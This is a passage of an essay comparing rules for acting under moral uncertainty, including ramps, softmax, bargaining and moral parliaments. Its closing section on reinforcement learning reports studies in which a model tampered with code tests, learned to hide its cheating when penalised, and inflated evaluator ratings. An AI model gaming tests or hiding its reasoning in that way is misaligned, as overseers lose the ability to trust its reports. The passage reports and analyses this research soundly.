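She loses nothing at p*, where the policies tie, or at the ends of the ramp, where she stops mixing. At a distance x above p*, she follows b with probability (δ − x)/(2δ) and loses x · (Δu + Δv) when she does. Her expected loss is the product of the two, which is greatest at x = δ/2, where it equals δ · (Δu + Δv)/8. The table gives the results for A and B.

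| δ | Change in y as p goes from 0.49 to 0.51 | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.125 |

In the last row the ramp covers the whole scale, so y equals p.

No rule that changes as gradually as the ramp can have a smaller greatest loss, as long as there is room to mix on both sides of p*. Suppose y never changes more than k times as fast as p. If y is at most 1/2 at p*, it is at most 3/4 at a credence of p* + 1/(4k). The agent then follows b at least a quarter of the time and loses at least (Δu + Δv)/(16k). If y is above 1/2 at p*, she loses at least as much at p* − 1/(4k). The ramp has k = 1/(2δ), and its greatest loss equals this minimum. For A and B, an agent who wants y to change no faster than her credence must accept a loss of at least 0.125 at some credence.

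Some people may follow a ramp without meaning to. Suppose Alice maximises but misjudges her credence, with an error equally likely to be anywhere between −δ and δ. The chance that she thinks her credence is above p* is then (p − p* + δ)/(2δ), which is also the formula for y.

Mixing makes Alice's probabilities moderate, but her actions are still extreme. With δ = 0.1 and a credence of 0.51, she keeps all her spare money with probability 0.55 and otherwise gives it all away. If she draws a new random number every month, she will reverse herself about every other month even though her credence doesn't change. If she draws one number at the start and sticks to it, she will follow A whenever y is above that number. Her policy then jumps once, at a credence between 0.4 and 0.6 that depends on the draw.

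### Softmax choice

The *softmax* rule replaces the ramp with a smooth curve. It makes the probability of each policy proportional to e^(U/τ), where U is the policy's combined utility and τ (tau) is a positive number called the temperature. With two policies,

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(a) − U(b))/τ)).

A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a temperature close to zero makes it nearly the same as maximising. At p*, y rises (Δu + Δv)/(4τ) times as fast as p.

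If one policy is better than the other by g, the agent picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(g/τ)), so her expected loss is g/(1 + e^(g/τ)). This loss peaks at about 0.28τ, when g is about 1.28τ. For A and B with τ = 0.1, y rises from 0.45 to 0.55 as the credence goes from 0.49 to 0.51, much as on the ramp with δ = 0.1. The greatest loss is 0.028, compared with 0.025 on the ramp.

Unlike the ramp, softmax always gives both options some probability. To make y change no faster than p, the agent needs a temperature of 0.5. If she then became certain of theory 1, she would still follow B about 12% of the time, with no doubt to justify it.

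The loss can also be larger when there are more than two policies, because many small probabilities add up. With ten equally good inferior policies, the agent can lose up to 1.2τ, and with ten thousand she can lose up to 6.4τ. Duplicate policies also change the probabilities. If Alice lists keeping her money twice, under slightly different descriptions, her chance of keeping it at a credence of 0.5 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She also has to decide how large a gap in combined utility counts as small, because multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. The ramp doesn't require this decision, because δ is a difference in credence.

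### Aversion to risk across theories

An agent might instead dislike policies that do very badly on one of her theories, even when they do correspondingly well on another. She can express this with a concave function φ, one that rises less steeply as payoffs increase. She applies φ to each theory's expected payoff and then weights the results by her credences:

W = p · φ(u) + (1 − p) · φ(v).

If φ is the square root, the best mixture of A and B satisfies

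y/(1 − y) = (p/(1 − p))².

The probability of following A is 0.52 at a credence of 0.51, 0.69 at 0.6 and 0.99 at 0.9. The loss peaks at about 0.067, when the credence is near 0.35 or 0.65. Alice's budget followed the same formula when η was 0.5. In that case the curvature came from the theories' diminishing returns, so dividing the money maximised combined utility. Here both theories value A and B linearly, and the curvature comes from the agent's attitude to being wrong.

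This rule favours mixing only because the agent averages over the coin *before* applying φ. At p = 0.5, an even mixture has an expected payoff of 0.5 on each theory, so W is √0.5, or about 0.71. Once the coin has landed, she has either A or B, and each has a W of 0.5.

Without randomisation, the best policy still jumps. For each unmixed policy, φ(u) and φ(v) are fixed, so W is a straight line in p, and the best policy on a finite menu switches where two lines cross. With only A and B, the switch is still at 0.5 and just as large as before.

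However, risk aversion can make a poor compromise worth choosing. Policy E, worth 0.45 on both theories, was never best for a maximiser. Under the square root, its W is about 0.67 at every credence, while A's is p and B's is 1 − p. The agent should follow E whenever her credence is between 0.33 and 0.67, and each of her two switches is smaller than the one from B to A. Just below the upper switch, she gives up 0.22 in combined utility by choosing E over the more extreme A.

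The rule also requires more than a common unit for the two theories. Adding 1 to every payoff on theory 1 does not change what a maximiser chooses. Under this rule, however, theory 1's payoffs now look high whatever the agent does, so at a credence of 0.5 she should follow B with certainty instead of mixing evenly. To apply the rule, she must know which payoff levels on the two theories are equally good, and philosophers find levels at least as hard to compare as differences.

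### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, remove the need for either comparison. They treat the theories as players who must agree on a policy, and borrow a solution from the mathematician John Nash. The agent picks the policy that maximises

(u − d₁)^p · (v − d₂)^(1 − p).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs the players would get if they failed to agree (the *disagreement point*), and neither player accepts less.

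If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the product for a mixture of A and B is y^p · (1 − y)^(1 − p). It is greatest when p/y equals (1 − p)/(1 − y), so y = p. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the same result for any two options that the theories rank in opposite orders, if the disagreement point combines the worst available payoff on each theory. The agent then chooses each theory's preferred option with probability equal to her credence in that theory.

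For A and B, the loss when the credence p is above 0.5 is (1 − p) · (2p − 1). It peaks at 0.125 when p is 0.75, where the agent gets 0.625 instead of the possible 0.75. No rule that never changes y faster than p has a smaller maximum loss.

Maximising this product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so bargaining is a form of risk aversion with the logarithm as φ. But bargaining needs no common scale, because it measures gains from the disagreement point. Multiplying a theory's payoffs by a thousand multiplies the product by a constant, and adding a number to them moves the disagreement point by the same amount, so neither changes the choice. Splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't change it either, because the exponents add, whereas under My Favourite Theory such a split can change the choice.

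When a good compromise is available, a bargainer chooses it over the same range of credences as a maximiser, but leaves it gradually. Suppose a third policy is worth 0.7 on both theories, and the disagreement point is still (0, 0). Both agents choose this compromise when p, the credence in theory 1, is between 0.3 and 0.7. Above 0.7, the maximiser switches entirely to A, while the bargainer mixes the compromise with A so that her payoff on theory 1 equals p. At 0.85 she mixes them evenly, which gives payoffs of (0.85, 0.35) and an expected value 0.075 lower than the maximiser's.

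### What happens if the theories don't agree

The result depends heavily on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst payoff on each theory, the random dictator's expected payoffs, or something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. The theories don't literally bargain, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever point gives the most satisfactory rule.

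For mixtures of A and B, a fixed disagreement point gives a payoff on theory 1 of

d₁ + p · (1 − d₁ − d₂),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1.

| Disagreement point | Payoff on theory 1 at p = 0.49 | At p = 0.51 | Credences at which the agent mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 to 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0 to 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| (−10, −10) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.476 to 0.524 |
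| (0, −9) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.1 |

In the second row, theory 1 is already half satisfied without an agreement, so it ends up at least half satisfied however improbable it is. In the fourth row, failing to agree would be a disaster on both theories. Any agreement is then such a large gain that the logarithm is almost linear across the possible agreements, and the bargainer acts almost like a maximiser. The same formula governed Jane's gift when other donors already funded both of her causes. With a fixed disagreement point, a bargaining rule never makes the choice jump here, but the choice can change arbitrarily steeply as credences shift.

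The last row shows the effect of adding an option nobody would choose. If the menu includes a policy worth 0 on theory 1 and −9 on theory 2, the worst available payoffs are (0, −9), and the agent should always follow A once her credence in theory 1 reaches 0.1. The terrible option had a similar effect under min–max normalisation. Taking the worst payoffs only from policies on the frontier, an alternative Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention, avoids this.

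Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a different disagreement point for their *Moral Marketplace Theory*, which supports the proportional split in Torn Up. Each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the credence in that theory. If the representatives can't agree, each spends her share as her theory recommends. Since the credences already determine the shares, the philosophers maximise the product of the gains without exponents. They note that this product favours even gains, so an agreement with gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beats one with gains of 2 and 6 (product 12).

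When Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the representatives agree to buy bed nets. The philosophers work out only that case, but the same method and payoffs (10 or −10 for fertility treatment and contraception, 3 for bed nets) can be used to calculate the outcome as her credence in total utilitarianism rises.

| Credence in total utilitarianism | Share for fertility treatment under bargaining | Share under maximising |
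|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, bed nets get the rest of the gift. Under bargaining, fertility treatment gets nothing until the credence reaches 0.545, and its share then rises linearly, whereas a maximiser switches the whole gift at 0.65. At a credence of 0.8, the bargainer's gift is worth about 4.7 in combined utility, compared with 6 for the maximiser's.

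The marketplace also removes a jump at zero credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car but could use the money to save a child's life. Common-sense morality permits either choice, while Peter Singer's utilitarianism requires him to donate. If common-sense morality ranks the two acts as equally choiceworthy, a maximiser with any credence in Singer's view should give everything, while one with no credence in it may buy the car. In the marketplace, the Singer representative can donate her own share of the money but has nothing to offer the common-sense representative for the rest. George may give more than the Singer representative's share, but the minimum he must give equals his credence in Singer's view, so it rises gradually from nothing to everything as that credence increases.

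Bargaining has a drawback that maximising on a fixed scale doesn't. Its result depends on which decisions the representatives settle together, as in Jenny's choices about killing and giving. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the bargain should cover whatever plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily plan two choices at once, so she should settle them together, but the bargain can't cover the rest of her life because nobody can plan that in full. On this view, however, someone who learned to plan further ahead might have to act differently today, even if her credences and immediate options were the same.

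In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising. In the published paper (2024), they call it an open question which is better. The version of maximising they have in mind also compares theories by the structure of their rankings, so, like bargaining, it avoids an outside exchange rate.

### Moral parliaments

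In Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's moral parliament, delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, according to Bostrom's 2009 summary (reprinted in the forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*).

An ordinary majority vote would give 51 delegates out of 100 complete control. They would have no reason to bargain, and the agent's policy would jump at a credence of 0.5. The proposed remedy, which a commenter on the post restates, is for the delegates to *think* that the result is random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Every vote then seems worth having, so even a majority will make deals. In Bostrom's version, the parliament then takes the option with the most votes. The agent therefore doesn't choose at random, but her policy still jumps at 0.5 if the delegates find nothing to trade. This version also requires the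 delegates to be wrong about how their parliament works.

Newberry and Ord propose *proportional-chances voting*, in which the delegates negotiate and cast one vote each, and an actual random draw then selects an option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. They favour this system partly because it prevents a tyranny of the majority. When A and B are the only options, the delegates have nothing to trade, so the agent follows A with probability p, as in Nash bargaining, and her greatest loss is again 0.125.

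In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, which favours the pie, and 30% that vertebrates count too, which favours the linguine. She has 10% credence that all animals count, clams included, which favours the curry. Her remaining 20% is in a rule against eating pork, which permits the linguine and the curry. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think maximising would probably select the curry, because the stakes for animals are so much higher than the differences in Kira's enjoyment.

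Suppose the delegates make no deals and those who object only to pork divide their votes equally. Proportional-chances voting then gives the pie and the linguine a 40% chance each and the curry 20%. If six percentage points of credence move from the human-centred view to the one that includes vertebrates, My Favourite Theory switches from the pie to the linguine. Proportional-chances voting lowers the pie's chance to 34% and raises the linguine's to 46%.

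Without vote trading, the vote ignores the stakes, and Kira has a 40% chance of eating a pie that she is 60% sure it is wrong to eat. Delegates who count only human welfare care little about one dinner and might trade away their votes on it, but only if the parliament has other matters to decide.

The table compares the rules on A and B.

| Rule | Probability of A at p = 0.51 | At p = 0.75 | Greatest loss |
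|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ramp, δ = 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.028 |
| Risk aversion, square root | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.067 |
| Nash bargaining from (0, 0) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Proportional-chances voting | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

### The independence axiom and the value of a fair chance

Under all the gradual rules, the agent mixes A and B at credences where one of them is better. If she follows such a rule because she prefers the mixture to both A and B, she violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if she likes X at least as much as Y, she also likes a gamble between X and Z at least as much as a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.

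Suppose she likes A at least as much as B, and let Z be A. A coin toss between A and A is A, so the axiom implies that she likes A at least as much as a coin toss between A and B. The same reasoning applies to any odds, and to an agent who prefers B. A mixture can therefore never be better than both of its parts.

Someone who violates the axiom can get stuck tossing a coin. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 and applies the square-root rule. She would rather toss a coin to decide whether to give her money away than simply keep it or give it. If the result is to give, she again faces a choice between giving and tossing, and under her rule she again prefers to toss. The same happens if the result is to keep the money. She will go on tossing unless she can bind herself to the first result or has a reason to treat it as special.

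Dividing money isn't a gamble, so Jane does not violate the axiom just by splitting her fortune. But if both theories are linear in money, a 60:40 split gives each theory the same expected payoff as a 60:40 lottery. A rule that depends only on those payoffs must permit the lottery if it permits the split.

The economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known defence of such preferences in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other, but tossing a coin seems better than either because it gives both a fair chance. An agent torn between two theories might likewise want to give each a fair chance of guiding her.

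Defenders of the axiom reply that the coin toss changes the outcomes, because getting the good after a fair toss is different from getting it through favouritism. If we include the fairness of the procedure in the description of each outcome, preferring the toss no longer violates the axiom. This also explains why nobody needs to toss again, since both people have already had their chance.

We can work out how much an agent would have to value fair chances in order to mix. Suppose she adds c · y · (1 − y) to her combined utility, a bonus that is zero when she follows one policy for certain and greatest when the chances are equal. For A and B, the best probability is then

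y = 1/2 + (2p − 1)/(2c),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. This is the ramp, with δ = c/2. An agent who thought an even chance was worth 0.05 would have a c of 0.2, and would follow the ramp with δ = 0.1. By her own standards she would lose nothing. (Softmax has a similar interpretation. It maximises combined utility plus τ times the *entropy* of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is.)

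The source of this bonus is unclear, since neither of Alice's theories has to value giving the other a chance. Diamond's coin gives a chance to two people who each have a claim, whereas a theory has no claims and can't be wronged. A child without a bed net is no better off because the theory that favoured buying one had a 45% chance. Diamond's argument is therefore much stronger for people who disagree with one another than for one person who is unsure. Someone who thinks that theories do deserve a proportional say can accept the bonus, but that is a further moral view, about which she could also be uncertain.

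### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same trade-off between a policy's stability and the reward it earns. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman brought moral uncertainty into the field in 2021 with *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with a separate reward function for each theory. One of their methods, Nash voting, gave each theory a limited budget of votes to spend on actions. It could be insensitive to the stakes, which the other method, variance voting, was meant to correct. By the finite-menu argument, if such an agent takes the action with the most votes, its choice must still jump at some point as credences shift.

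Xu's analysis of language models gives more general results. If the reward for every action in every situation changes by at most ε, the value of the best course of action after any given step changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound, called a Lipschitz condition, means the values are stable even at the ties where the best policy jumps. Randomising equally among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because if m actions tie and an arbitrarily small change in reward favours one of them, its probability rises from 1/m to 1.

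He then considers *entropy regularisation*, in which training rewards the policy for staying unpredictable. A coefficient α sets the size of this bonus. The optimal policy is then a softmax over long-run values, with α as the temperature, and Xu proves that in any situation it changes by at most

(change in reward) / (2α · (1 − γ)).

He measures the change in the policy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to the same set of actions.

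Xu keeps the weights on the different reward functions fixed and varies the rewards, but the bound also covers changes in credence. If both theories' rewards lie between 0 and 1, the combined reward changes by no more than p does. For a single choice between A and B, with γ = 0 and α = 0.1, the bound means the probability of A can change at most five times as fast as the credence, and softmax reaches exactly that rate at p*.

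The guarantee is much weaker over longer sequences. With the same α, the policy can change up to 50 times as fast as the credence when γ is 0.9, and up to 500 times as fast when γ is 0.99. At 0.99, the bound allows a credence shift of 0.002 to change the policy completely. The bound also applies to each step separately, so two policies that differ by 0.01 at every step can still diverge in about 63% of hundred-step runs. A higher α strengthens the guarantee but makes the policy more random. Xu acknowledges that a language model trained this way may give vaguer answers, or sometimes choose a flawed continuation that scores almost as well as the best one.

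Developers more often penalise moving away from the model they started with. Xu describes this penalty as a tie-breaker, because among equally rewarded policies it favours the one closest to the original. The starting model therefore influences the result, much as Alice's current policy did when switching was penalised.

Xu also experimented on a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles text and images. He trained it on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each kind. He then made two changes, one at a time.

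| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original three | Full set |
| Altered reward | Safety model slightly modified, other two unchanged | Full set |
| Altered data | Original three | About 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

The prompts he removed had been hard for human annotators to classify as unsafe or normal. He tested all three models on safety and human-value benchmarks unlike the training data and reports that each change shifted performance substantially.

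The result is what one would expect if policies jump at ties, but it doesn't establish that they do, because a steep but continuous response would look the same in a comparison of only two reward models. To tell them apart, one would have to make the change in reward progressively smaller and check whether the change in behaviour shrank with it. Xu calls the modification slight but doesn't give its size on the scale his theorem uses. He also notes that training noise can make separate runs differ, and the comparison has only one model for each condition. He acknowledges in an appendix that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation.

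Most of the other evidence in the paper is Xu's reinterpretation of experiments by other researchers. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests for its code when the grader checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model cheated less but learned to hide it. In another, training for correct mathematical answers raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of answers that met all the user's other instructions fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. In a third, training on human feedback raised evaluators' ratings by 9.4 points, but true performance fell by 1.8 points.

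These experiments show that models exploit whatever the reward leaves out. They are weak evidence of discontinuity because the researchers made large or unmeasured changes to the rewards, and a large change in reward can greatly change a model's behavior without any threshold being crossed. Xu concedes this limitation for the hidden cheating, where he says the size of the change is unknown, and for a further study that varied the mixture of training data.
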